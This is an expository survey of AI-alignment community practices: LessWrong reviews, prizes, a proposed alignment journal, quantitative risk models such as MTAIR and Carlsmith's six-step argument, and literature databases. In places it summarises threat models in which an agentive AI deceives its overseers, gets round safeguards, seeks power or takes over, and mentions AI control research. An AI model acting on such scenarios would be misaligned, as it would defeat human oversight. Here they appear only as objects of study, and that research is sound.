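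Kokotajlo explained in the comments on the review that he was not predicting an increase of twelve orders of magnitude in computing power. Suppose someone gives a probability *p* that such an increase would be enough and, for simplicity, spreads it evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude. The chance that the next six are enough is then *p*/2. If the thought experiment raises *p* from 30% to 80%, the chance for the next six has to rise from 15% to 40%, even if computing power never increases by all twelve.

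The reviewers' objection therefore missed the argument, but it showed where readers had trouble following the post. When Raemon included the review in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023), Kokotajlo conceded that he could have explained the point in more detail. He had relied on readers knowing Cotra's model, and a conversation with Shimi prompted him to write more about it. Another reviewer, quoted in the same post, credited Kokotajlo with raising an important question but thought his examples were fun but never connected the extra computation to particular capabilities.

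Kokotajlo's post came 8th for 2021, and the review of it came 144th out of 149 on the same ballot. Other replies have done badly too. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which disputes the idea that a consistent decision-maker must be pursuing a goal, made the top fifteen for 2018. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* came 123rd for 2021, and *There are no coherence theorems* came 200th for 2023. Yudkowsky's attack on the method behind Cotra's report came 94th. A reply is less useful to someone who hasn't read the original, so each ranking may be fair on its own, but someone who reads only the winners gets one side of each dispute.

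The 2022 Review left a dispute over *Simulators* unresolved. The post proposes thinking of a language model as a simulator that produces many different characters, instead of as an agent with a single goal. One reviewer in the Alignment Forum's collection says that its core thesis is wrong and has led many people to confident false conclusions, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which ranked 36th for 2023. Another reviewer first found *Simulators* obvious, then realised how much it helped to have a name for the idea. The author's own review retracts nothing and maintains that the post mostly makes uncontroversial claims, which people who find it controversial have misunderstood. Readers can learn more from these three reviews than from the post's karma.

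Some authors did retract claims. A 2022 post found that many measures of progress in computer chips lagged behind Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a later review, an author of the post called it technically accurate but possibly misleading. It had measured performance on 32-bit numbers, while AI developers now use less precise formats and specialised hardware. With these included, chips had improved faster than Moore's law. The author had used the slower figure in another post as a reason to expect advanced AI later, and now thought that argument was mostly wrong. The author had already published the new figures with the research group Epoch, so the review only attached the correction to both old posts.

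During the review of 2019's posts, Alex Turner published a rewritten version of *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*, which LessWrong lists as *2019 Review Rewrite*. The post uses simple mathematical models of decision-making to argue that gaining power helps with many different goals. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo published a review of his own earlier post on how quickly one AI project could gain a decisive advantage. After the first review, Pace had reported that many authors added new thinking or clearer explanations to their posts.

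Readers have also changed their minds during reviews. One LessWrong reviewer of *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between forecasters, reports starting close to Cotra's forecast and moving about halfway towards Kokotajlo's earlier date. The reviewer doesn't say that the dialogue caused the change, and a year of AI progress could have had the same effect. Raemon credits John Wentworth's review, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, with the most direct change to his picture of the world that year, though *AI Control* still came first in the annual review.

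### Prizes, books and a web page

The team has paid authors and reviewers modest sums. For the 2020 Review it set aside $10,000 for posts that did well in the vote and up to $5,000 more to match readers' donations. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023), Raemon awarded $800 to each of the two top posts. He also gave a prize to a dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, although it scored lower in the vote than the others in its prize group and he found it hard to read. For the 2022 Review, the team chose 31 of 227 reviews for prizes of $50 to $200, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). The prizes total $2,900, less the share of two winners whom the team had already paid to write reviews.

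The donations are unusually good evidence that posts influenced readers, because donors spent their own money. One member of the team gave $50 for a post on indoor lighting that had led them to buy lamps, and $100 for a post on nuclear war that had lowered their estimate of how much nuclear risk matters compared with other dangers. Other donors paid authors for changing their view of economic growth as a measure of AI progress, or for a year of Covid updates. This influence came from the posts, while the review gave people an occasion to report it and a button for donating.

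The review's most visible product was a series of printed book sets. *A Map that Reflects the Territory* collected essays from 2018 and opened for pre-order in December 2020, ten months after the vote results. *The Engines of Cognition* followed in December 2021, and *The Carving of Reality*, with posts from 2020, in August 2023. Raemon explained that the team chose posts by going down the vote ranking until it ran out of room, skipping those that made no sense in a book, such as a very long yearly review of AI charities that few people would need three years later.

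A commenter on the first results doubted that the books were worthwhile, since only 59 people had voted and the team might have to sell 500 to 1,000 copies. Someone replied that people who hadn't voted might read them too. Without sales figures, the karma and comments on the book announcements give a rough idea of interest on the site. The first announcement earned 190 karma and 110 comments, the second 174 and 56, and the third 131 and 22.

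There was no book for 2021. By the time the third set came out, eighteen months after its vote, the results for 2021 were already half a year old. In the next round the team switched to a web page, which *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) presented less than four weeks after the vote. The page, now called "Best of LessWrong", shows the top fifty posts of every year in six "books", two of them on AI strategy and technical AI safety. It has no word limit, and, unlike with a printed book, the team could add reviews later. The books probably ended more because of the delay and the work each set took than because of a lack of buyers. One reader of the new page found the large artwork distracting and worried that people would read posts for their looks.

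The same announcement introduced prediction markets on which posts would win, part of an effort to keep people thinking about the review all year. In one market, users bet play money on whether "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024", part of a yearly survey of alignment research, would make the top fifty. The market opened at 14%, and a single trader had moved it to 24%. The previous year's survey had come 46th, so there was a good case for a price above 14%. But the 24% price was one person's opinion, and readers would learn more from a sentence explaining it.

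### Review beyond LessWrong

The EA Forum copied the procedure in December 2021 to review its first decade, covering everything posted before 2021. The organisers paid $10,000 for the top posts and $2,500 to reviewers. The Forum had more than 4,000 posts, but some users complained that much of the best effective altruism research had appeared elsewhere, and others copied pieces over so that people could vote on them. One user wanted to write a careful criticism of an old post only if it had done well in the first round, but the site didn't show the vote totals. The EA Forum's page on the review describes it in the past tense. A review of a whole decade has no obvious follow-up a year later, whereas LessWrong has new posts to review every winter.

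Alignment researchers have also discussed holding their own review. The LessWrong team wrote in *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023) that many people wanted more review. The team had hesitated to set up anything official because the field had no shared standards of quality and nobody on the team had time to maintain such a system.

The post named Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, among those who had talked about the problem. Both replied in the comments that they doubted a review would work. Shah thought that much alignment writing was confused, but that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, whereas the feedback he found useful was about the details. Private feedback was much easier for him to give than a public review, which might take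 ten times the work because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds.

A commenter objected that reviewers can help as long as they make different mistakes from the authors. If an author misses 40% of the flaws in a paper and a reviewer independently misses 40%, together they miss 16%. Shah accepted that he had overstated his argument but still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems. His prediction makes sense if people in one small field tend to overlook the same things, because then a reviewer adds little.

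The reviews of 2022's alignment posts, written about a year later, partly support him. In many, the reviewer endorses the post and says they often link to it. One reviewer calls their own contribution "basically a trivial review to allow the post to be voted on". Others are detailed. One reviewer spent about eight hours reviewing a post on a method for finding out what language models know, half of them rereading the paper and earlier work. Eight hours is a lot to ask of an unpaid volunteer for each of several dozen posts.

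Raemon replied to Shah that detailed criticism may be most useful soon after publication, and broader judgement two years later. One commenter proposed a journal to provide the early criticism, with paid reviewers, a decision within a week on whether to consider a paper, and a first review within two weeks. Others had suggested journals and conferences before, but nobody had carried out the idea.

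*An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (2026) announced a project along these lines. Its organisers argue that peer review benefits everyone but that individual reviewers have little reason to do it. Existing journals and conferences lack suitable reviewers for some kinds of alignment work, and the organisers think none is fast enough. According to *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies*, the journal will pay its reviewers. For each accepted paper, one reviewer will also write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work.

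The journal's scope is harder to settle. jessriedel, a physicist involved in the project, worries that even a slight impression of lax standards could damage it at the start. Separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical work might limit the damage, but he considers them risky for a journal that isn't yet established. It is therefore unclear whether the journal would publish much of the forum's conceptual writing, including posts like *Simulators* and *Thoughts on Human Models*, whose readers disagreed about what the argument was.

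## Maps and quantitative models of the arguments about AI risk, 2019 to 2025

Readers can learn from a review whether a post has held up, but not which other beliefs its conclusion depends on. In August 2019, three months before the first annual review opened, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, drew a diagram of such dependencies. They wanted *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) to help researchers find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their view of a larger dispute. Over the next six years, other people turned the diagram into a much larger map, calculated a probability of catastrophe from one version of the argument, and tried to get language models to do this kind of work.

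### The 2019 diagram

Most boxes in the diagram hold a hypothesis worded as a question. Others hold problems, scenarios or research approaches. An arrow means that an answer in one box gives some reason to believe or work on what is in the next. Some arrows are labeled Yes, No or Defer, with a few words of reasoning. Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows stand for evidence, not logical implication, and that anyone who disagrees with the reasoning beside an arrow shouldn't follow it.

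One path starts at *Agentive AGI?*, the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. AGI here means a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A yes answer is a reason to expect *Inconspicuous failure*, a catastrophe that is overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate, because such an agent would look for a way round every safeguard and might deceive its overseers until it could act freely. Expecting this kind of failure supports *(Near) proof-level assurance*, the aim of establishing with almost mathematical certainty that a system is aligned.

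Someone who answers no may instead expect "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of specialised systems with no overall goal. They have more reason to think that people can correct problems as they appear. Others would defer the question because they think nobody understands agency well enough to answer it. Two researchers who disagree about whether to work on mathematical guarantees may find that their disagreement stems from different views about agents. The diagram does not show how confident each of them is, such as whether one is 90% sure and the other 55%.

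Cottier and Shah kept the scope of their diagram narrow. They left out premises that they thought most people in AI safety accepted, such as the orthogonality thesis, and included an idea only if somebody had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. A commenter pointed out that the diagram also omitted the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default, which affects how far anyone can rely on correcting problems later. Cottier agreed that this was a crux. He said that the scope reflected personal interest as well as importance, and that he and Shah had not designed the diagram to guide what people work on.

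The diagram was also hard to maintain. Cottier had made it in Google Drawings, which does not store the reasons for the boxes and lines. When a reader asked about one arrow a few months later, Cottier was no longer certain why he had drawn it. In October 2021, another reader tried to use the diagram to analyse technology companies and found arrows missing. For example, there was no arrow from comprehensive AI services to correcting problems along the way, although better tools ought to make correction easier. The reader began rebuilding the diagram in software for probability networks, then stopped to ask whether anyone still used the diagram or had a newer version.

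About thirty later posts and comments link to the diagram, the last from December 2022. Three are issues of Shah's own newsletter, and several are notes by one enthusiastic user. The most substantial use was in a project that Cottier took part in.

### A larger map

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) aimed to extend the diagram and then turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. It began under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which funded it for one year. Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the laboratory led a team of sixteen, some of them volunteers.

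When the year ended, the members from outside the laboratory continued with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $80,000 for Manheim to build "understanding of the structure of risks from AI to inform prioritization". The entry doesn't name MTAIR, but its description and date fit the project. Eth was a guest manager at the fund in that round, although the Future of Humanity Institute paid for his work on the project. Englander continued under a grant from another Johns Hopkins institute.

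The team published its map in eight Alignment Forum posts starting in August 2021, and the index page *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) lists them in order. The members who built each part wrote the post about it. The team drew the map in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams, which are graphs of uncertain quantities and decisions with arrows showing dependence. An oval represents one uncertain question, and a box with a thick border represents a module that opens into its own diagram. An arrow from one question to another means that learning about one changes the estimate of the other, whether or not one causes the other. The arrows never form a loop, so the software can work through the graph from inputs to outcomes.

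| Part of the map | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI methods; races between developers; analogies such as human evolution |
| Development of AI | Routes to high-level machine intelligence, the team's term for AI likely to transform the world; how suddenly AI improves; whether training produces systems with goals of their own |
| Safety research | What different research agendas could change |
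| Outcomes | Takeover by one AI system or a coalition; gradual loss of control without a takeover |

The map keeps the question about agents and adds more steps after it. Whether an advanced system is an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could do so is a separate dispute. Both affect how fast AI could improve, and therefore how much time people would have to respond. Readers who reject the conclusion can find the step where they disagree with the team.

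The team wanted feedback as a form of expert consultation. On the Alignment Forum, three of the eight posts received 25 of the 26 comments. Four posts received none, including the last, which asked how the team should consult experts. Readers may have commented on the LessWrong copies, but the lack of response resembles what Shah experienced with the newsletter.

In June 2022 the team summarized the work in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, a report that draws on a literature review and conversations with experts. The report describes the software as an "initial" implementation that can take probability estimates as input.

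### The plan for the numbers

The team needed a number for every question in the map to calculate a probability of catastrophe. It planned to collect estimates from experts, let users replace them with their own, and have the software repeatedly draw random values and record how often each outcome followed. In 2021, Englander told a commenter that the team had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal questioning of experts.

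The arithmetic shows how large the task was. In a network of yes-or-no questions, each question needs a probability for every combination of answers to the questions that feed into it. With *k* questions feeding in, that makes

2ᵏ

numbers, or 8 when *k* is 3 and 64 when *k* is 6. A dozen questions with three inputs each would already need 96 estimates from every expert, unless the modellers assumed some simpler rule for combining the inputs.

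The team also doubted that experts would interpret a question the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post of the sequence, gives the example of "mesa-optimizers", systems that become goal-seekers through training. Researchers disagree about what the term means. Those who don't already worry about mesa-optimizers may be unable to give a useful answer, so a survey would overrepresent those who do.

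The team wanted to find out what people meant before asking for numbers, so it borrowed pile sorting from anthropology. An expert gets cards with AI safety terms, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and adds cards for anything missing. Meanwhile, an interviewer asks why two cards belong together and whether other people would agree. The team had tried this on its own members but not on outside experts, and it had not worked out how to summarise the results without lengthy discussion.

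Choosing the experts was also difficult. Questions about definitions required people in AI safety, while others required machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. The most knowledgeable people had the least time, and there were good reasons to think that generalist forecasters predicted better than any of them. The team acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than any estimates added to it.

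### Six probabilities multiplied together

When the team published a working calculation in 2023, it did not use its own map. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had broken the argument into six steps and given each a probability. They concern what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, can plan, and understand their strategic position in the world:

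1. APS systems become feasible to build by a chosen date, such as 2070.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways is much harder than building ones that do but seem useful.
4. People deploy misaligned systems anyway, and these cause a very large catastrophe.
5. The human response fails, and the systems take over completely.
6. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely curtails it.

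Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, so multiplying the six gives the overall probability. This method needs far fewer numbers than the larger map, because nobody has to estimate what happens when an earlier step fails.

Users can enter their own six estimates with sliders in a web browser, or choose those of Carlsmith or of the AI safety researchers who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Carlsmith's estimates give a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The reviewers' median is 9.15%, but their results differ greatly. One set of estimates in the walkthrough gives 0.37%, which the team expected many AI safety specialists to find wildly optimistic.

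The team also added what it called outside views, judgements that compare AI risk with similar cases instead of reasoning through a mechanism. One is an analogy with humans displacing other species. Others are based on how often past predictions of extinction or of transformative technology have come true. Users decide how much these judgements bear on the risk and how much weight to give them beside Carlsmith's six steps. The weights let users account for a common complaint, which the team took seriously, that long abstract arguments often fail in ways nobody can identify in advance.

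### Disagreement as a distribution

The model also adds a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over probabilities. If one expert gives a step a 10% probability and another gives it 70%, the model can use both estimates to calculate a range of results, whereas a simple average would hide the disagreement.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an argument has three steps with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The result is

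0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096.

If the 0.4 is the average of two experts' estimates, 0.1 and 0.7, the resulting risks are 0.024 and 0.168. Their mean is still 0.096, but one expert's estimate of the risk is seven times the other's.

The mean behaves differently from the median once there is disagreement about more than one step. Let the last step also be either 0.1 or 0.5, again with a mean of 0.3, and combine the answers in every possible way:

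| Middle step | Last step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.280 |

The mean is still 0.096, but the median has fallen to 0.048. Most combinations contain at least one low number, which is enough to make the product small.

For each of the six steps, the team converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and used their spread to fit a normal distribution. Any value drawn from this distribution converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The software then drew a probability for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this many times.

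*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 post by the user Froolow, had argued that allowing for uncertainty in Carlsmith's six numbers makes the estimated risk smaller. The team's model reproduces this effect. When the spread around Carlsmith's own estimates increases, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%. But if the argument has the opposite form, so that catastrophe happens *unless* six problems are all solved, greater uncertainty makes the risk appear larger, even though rewording the argument can't change the actual risk.

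The team's explanation rests on an identity for two uncertain quantities:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

Here E is the mean, and cov, the covariance, measures how much *x* and *y* rise and fall together. If the experts' answers to different steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product doesn't depend on how spread out the answers are. Someone who wants one probability to act on should use the mean, so the fall in the median doesn't show that the risk is smaller. In the model the mean also falls very slightly, because the team held each step's median fixed instead of its mean.

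The same mathematics gives a real effect in an earlier analysis of why humanity has seen no extraterrestrials, which found that uncertainty about each factor greatly raises the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. That chance depends on how much of the distribution for the number of civilisations falls below one, not on the distribution's mean.

This defence of the mean is right, but it assumes independence, which the team admits probably doesn't hold. Suppose one expert in the invented example gives both low answers and the other gives both high ones. Only the top and bottom rows of the table remain, and the mean rises by half, to 0.144. People who expect alignment to be hard may well also expect the response to a failing AI system to go badly. If so, the model's mean is too low.

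Treating the steps as independent also affects what the distribution means. The team's curve gives a 50% probability that an expert puts the risk below 1%, although the reviewers' median was 9.15%. At least part of the gap probably arises because the software draws each step separately, creating simulated experts who combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's optimism about the response. A reader who takes the curve as a survey of real experts will therefore think specialists are less worried than they are.

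### Finding cruxes

People who accept the same steps can use the model to find a crux by arithmetic. Because the model multiplies their answers, the ratio between two people's results equals the product of the ratios between their answers at each step. In the three-step example, 0.168 is seven times 0.024, and the whole difference comes from the middle step, where one person answered 0.7 and the other 0.1. If they had disagreed a little about every step, no single question could have settled the dispute.

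The results table has blanks for a few reviewers who were reluctant to use Carlsmith's breakdown into steps at all, so the medians leave out the people with the most basic objection. The MTAIR team had separated disputes about numbers, such as when AI will surpass humans, from disputes about concepts, such as whether AI systems will be aligned by default. The larger map could represent both, but the 2023 model mostly handles disputes about numbers.

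Evidence also suggests that some disagreement isn't about any step in the argument. The team cites a study in which forecasters with strong track records and AI safety specialists agreed on many predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. The forecasters seemed to distrust this kind of argument in general. The weight on outside views expresses that distrust as a number. Two people who differ only on this weight will learn that it is the source of their disagreement, but not how to resolve it.

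Other researchers have looked for cruxes by consulting forecasters and AI specialists. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI specialists and three highly skilled forecasters, and asked the specialists to build small networks of forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk. MTAIR took its structure largely from the literature, so it mostly recorded disputes that researchers had already written down. Its pile-sorting sessions might have uncovered others, but only if outside experts had taken part.

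The team's main evidence that models settle arguments comes from California, where 22 organisations had argued for years over what to do with old oil platforms. Once they had a model to discuss, 20 of them agreed on a plan, which the state wrote into law. But those organisations were choosing between a few known options and could look for one that most of them would accept. People who disagree about whether future AI systems will seek power can't settle the question by compromise.

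### Routes and respondents

Carlsmith's steps follow one route to catastrophe, and its probability equals the total risk only if there are no others. In the simplest case, with independent routes of probability *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the three-step route has a probability of 0.096 and the model leaves out another route with a probability of 0.05, the total is about 0.14. Adding a missing route can only raise the total. Breaking an argument into more steps doesn't help, because each step makes the product smaller, and people estimating a long chain may forget some of the ways the outcome could still happen if a step fails.

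Sammy Martin, a member of the team, held a workshop on the model with research fellows, who found gaps of this kind. Several kinds of takeover fitted the steps badly. An AI system might gain control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing the trillion dollars of damage that the calculation requires. Rapid changes in society could also lead to disaster without any power-seeking system. Even on the main route, some developers may succeed at alignment although it is hard, so anyone estimating the later steps has to average over worlds with and without friendly AI systems to help with defence. The fellows thought that the model leaned towards optimism, but that simply reversing it into a list of things that must all go right would be too pessimistic.

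The team largely agreed and wrote that it was uncertain how to frame the problem. It suggested comparing Carlsmith's model with one in which survival is the outcome that requires many conditions, or cutting the six steps to three. It had planned to treat several conflicting models as competing experts, but it built only one in detail.

The results also depend heavily on whose estimates are used. The team notes that two experts on AI risk may answer the same question with 15% and 80%, whereas weather forecasters seldom differ that much. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and people who agreed to review a report about catastrophic AI are not a random sample of AI researchers. Users can select other reviewers or enter their own estimates to see how much the result changes. The workshop fellows wanted to give the outside views as much weight as Carlsmith's steps, which was more than the model's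 default.

Breaking a question into parts may produce better answers than asking for the total. A critic of another quantitative model of AI risk would rather have asked experts directly for the yearly risk. Krys replied that experts in the project's workshops had found narrower questions easier to answer. This supports using the method to estimate each step, but the combined estimate can still be wrong if the model treats dependent steps as independent or leaves out routes to the outcome.

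### After 2023

Readers of the 2023 article could load the model and change its inputs, but they needed a paid licence to change its structure, for example by adding a route to catastrophe. The model has about 150 objects, and the free edition of Analytica can edit only models with 101 or fewer. The desktop program runs only on Windows.

One commenter wondered whether the model would satisfy the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked for a mathematical model of the danger. There was a prediction market on whether he would get one. The reply from the team's side was that it plausibly should satisfy him. Technical steps could draw on explicit models, while steps about how people respond needed expert judgement or war games, as a forecast of war over Taiwan would.

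The article seems to have been the team's last large piece of work on the model, and they apparently never announced that the project had ended. The project's 2021 map covered many disputes without a full set of probabilities, while its 2023 model included probabilities but covered only one argument. Researchers do not appear to consult either one regularly, though the work did have a successor.

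### AMTAIR

MTAIR's successor was a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025). It developed software called AMTAIR that uses a language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network, which is a graph like MTAIR's with a table of probabilities for each question. The project's research proposal, *AMTAIR*, says that AI governance suffers from poor coordination because people working on technical safety, governance and policy lack the infrastructure to align their efforts, and it presents the software as a remedy.

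Meyer's software first cleans up the text and picks out the parts that contain arguments. The language model then extracts which claims influence which, and after that the probabilities. Between these two steps, a person can check the graph and correct wrong arrows. The program stores the result in a text format called BayesDown, checks that the arrows form no loops and that the probabilities are consistent, and builds the network. If this worked reliably, researchers could update a model by running the program on new papers, and Cottier might not have had to remember why he drew an arrow.

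Meyer's main test case was Carlsmith's report, which Meyer says suited the method well because Carlsmith gives every premise a number, says what each depends on, and documents his reasons. Forum posts seldom do any of this. An author may write that alignment might be possible with current methods but that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient on their own. A human reader follows this easily, but the software has to split it into separate claims and work out which way the arrows between them run. Meyer accepts that the criticism that automated extraction misses such nuance deserves serious consideration.

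Success with Carlsmith's argument may also come partly from memory, since the argument is widely discussed online and a language model could reproduce its structure without extracting it from the page. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín-Diz (2025), in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, had several language models propose the structure of a network and took a majority vote. They also checked whether the models already knew the test networks, and found that some well-known ones were useless as tests for this reason. A fairer test would use an argument written after the model's training ended.

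Most texts also leave out many of the probabilities a network needs, and a language model could supply them. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2026) treats probabilities from language models as a stand-in for expert opinion that can improve estimates when data are scarce. For AI risk, there are almost no data to correct a language model's estimates. A model that has read the forums would return a blend of what people wrote there, and a researcher who counted it as another expert would start the kind of information cascade that worried Shah.

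In May 2025 AMTAIR was still a prototype. Meyer planned shared editing, comments on individual probabilities and a record of how each model changed over time. A group would need these features to keep a model current, and Cottier and Shah's readers had wanted them in 2021.

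## Databases, datasets and search tools for the alignment literature, 2020 to 2026

Arguments about AI risk are scattered over journals, preprint servers, blogs and forums. Since 2020, small groups, mostly volunteers, have built three kinds of tool to help people find them. A *bibliographic database* lists works with their authors, dates and categories. A *text dataset* stores the works themselves in a machine-readable form. A *question-answering tool* searches such a dataset and writes an answer from the passages it finds. Most of these projects reused each other's material, so two people's decisions in 2020 about which works to count as safety research probably still affected what a chatbot could quote in 2023.

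### A bibliography sorted by hand

In December 2020, Angelica Deibel and Jess Riedel, the physicist who later worked on the alignment journal, published a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They wanted to help donors compare organisations by their research, and to give later projects, such as a continually updated review of the field, a starting point. The list is a library in Zotero, a program for managing references, and they also released copies as spreadsheets.

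To qualify, a work had to be written for other researchers, have substantial content on safety and not only on what AI can do, and be directly motivated by concern about TAI. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that would probably exist even without that concern. They thought this was necessary because far too many papers are merely relevant to safety, such as those on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. They set a very low bar for quality and didn't require peer review, but blog posts had to have become notable in the community.

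This rule is hard to apply because it depends on why someone wrote a paper, which may not be clear from the paper itself. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader proposed several papers by Dan Hendrycks. One of the database's makers thought them very borderline, because such work would probably exist even if nobody worried about TAI, but added them until the next yearly review. Hendrycks had been an early contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, so he was clearly interested in the subject. The rule is still reasonable for a donor who wants to know what their money brings about, but someone who wants every paper that might help with a technical problem needs a different list.

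Riedel and Deibel sorted more than 1,500 papers and kept about 930. They aimed for complete coverage only of the formally written research that 17 organisations had produced since 2016, which made up about 360 of the papers they kept. Turning a title into a full reference took two or three clicks in Zotero, and most of the time went to writing to authors and deciding on categories.

Their strangest result was a fall in technical safety research between 2019 and 2020.

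| Technical safety works | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| From everyone else | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 82 |
| Total with blog posts and other web pages | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in papers in 2020, and warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of their data. Most of the fall was in conference papers, which suggests that the pandemic was the cause, but conference papers on what they called meta safety (forecasting, governance and strategy) increased. Their sources were also slow to pick up new papers, because organisations often hadn't heard about their own researchers' latest work and review articles can't list work that came out after them. But that should have lowered the count for meta safety too, and it didn't. The fall is even odder because they dated published papers by publication, so a paper that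 had circulated since 2017 counted towards 2020 if it was published that year. Some of the research seems to have moved instead of disappearing, since work from outside the organisations grew by 13 papers while the organisations' output fell by 23. Blog posts also increased, but Riedel and Deibel admitted that they had collected those haphazardly.

The main result for donors was output by organisation. CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute produced the most technical safety research. When several organisations shared a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the paper and its citations equally between them, so two organisations with a joint paper cited thirty times were each credited with half a paper and fifteen citations. They conceded that the real contributions were seldom equal, but had no practical way to measure them. The method didn't suit some organisations at all.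 MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, and its only formal papers for 2020 were old preprints that had finally come out, so donors couldn't judge its research from the counts.

Riedel and Deibel asked readers to tell them if the database had informed a donation, and thought that maintaining it for a year would make an excellent side project for a graduate student. No student seems to have taken it on. A later commenter, who found the charts exceptionally informative, asked whether an update was likely and got no answer.

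### A search page, and a test for machines

Spreadsheets are hard to browse, so Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built a website on top of the database in a few weeks. He announced it in August 2021 as *AI Safety Papers*. It worked like a small Google Scholar, with summaries from the Alignment Newsletter beside the papers. Shah thought readers might prefer it to his own spreadsheet for searching old issues of the newsletter. One researcher who tried it started on an empty page, could not find a list of the tags, and found little of interest on their topic, but was delighted with the summaries because Google Scholar makes it hard to find commentary on a particular paper.

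The website depended on Riedel and Deibel for its data. They expected to update the database every several months if people were interested, and Gooen's institute would copy the changes. When the site opened, its newest data were eight months old.

The database probably also had a use its makers had not planned, as the source of *TAI safety research*, a text-classification task on the machine learning site Hugging Face. The task is to decide from a title and abstract whether a work is TAI safety research. Its records use Zotero's names for publication types, and its labels follow Riedel and Deibel's rule, which excludes articles for the general public. For example, a *New York Times* article about researchers who try to make AI safer is labelled "not TAI safety research". Riedel and Deibel had kept their rejected papers in the library with a tag, and a classification task needs both rejected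 and accepted papers.

### Collecting the texts themselves

In June 2022, participants in the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme that lets newcomers try out research, released the full texts of much of the alignment literature. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) used these texts to study the field in *Researching Alignment Research*. Their forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, explains that they started with Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers from other lists, taking care to exclude any that weren't about alignment. They also collected the Alignment Forum's posts and writing from other sites.

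For the analysis they used the two largest sources that didn't overlap, the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects lay close together. They then grouped the articles by *k-means*. This method starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until little changes. It tries to make the total

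Σ ‖*x* − *μ*(*x*)‖²

as small as possible, where *x* is an article's position and *μ*(*x*) the centre of its group.

The method can't choose *k* by making this total small, because the best total keeps falling as groups are added and reaches zero when every article is a group of its own. Kirchner and colleagues looked for the "elbow", the point after which another group helps much less, and settled on five. They named the groups by skimming the articles and looking at who had written the most:

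- *Agent alignment* deals with systems that act in an environment.
- *Alignment foundations* tries to give the field sound concepts and theory.
- *Tool alignment* deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- *AI governance* covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
- *Value alignment* is about finding out what people prefer and keeping AI systems from acting against it.

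They presented this as a fairly unbiased baseline for comparison with the maps that individual researchers had drawn. It is less biased than one person's map in some ways, but k-means divides any set of points into the number of groups it is given, even if there are no gaps between them, and the articles did form a continuum in the paper's two-dimensional plot. Authorship is better evidence that the groups are meaningful. The most prolific authors differed strongly from group to group, except for Stuart Armstrong, who published a great deal in all five.

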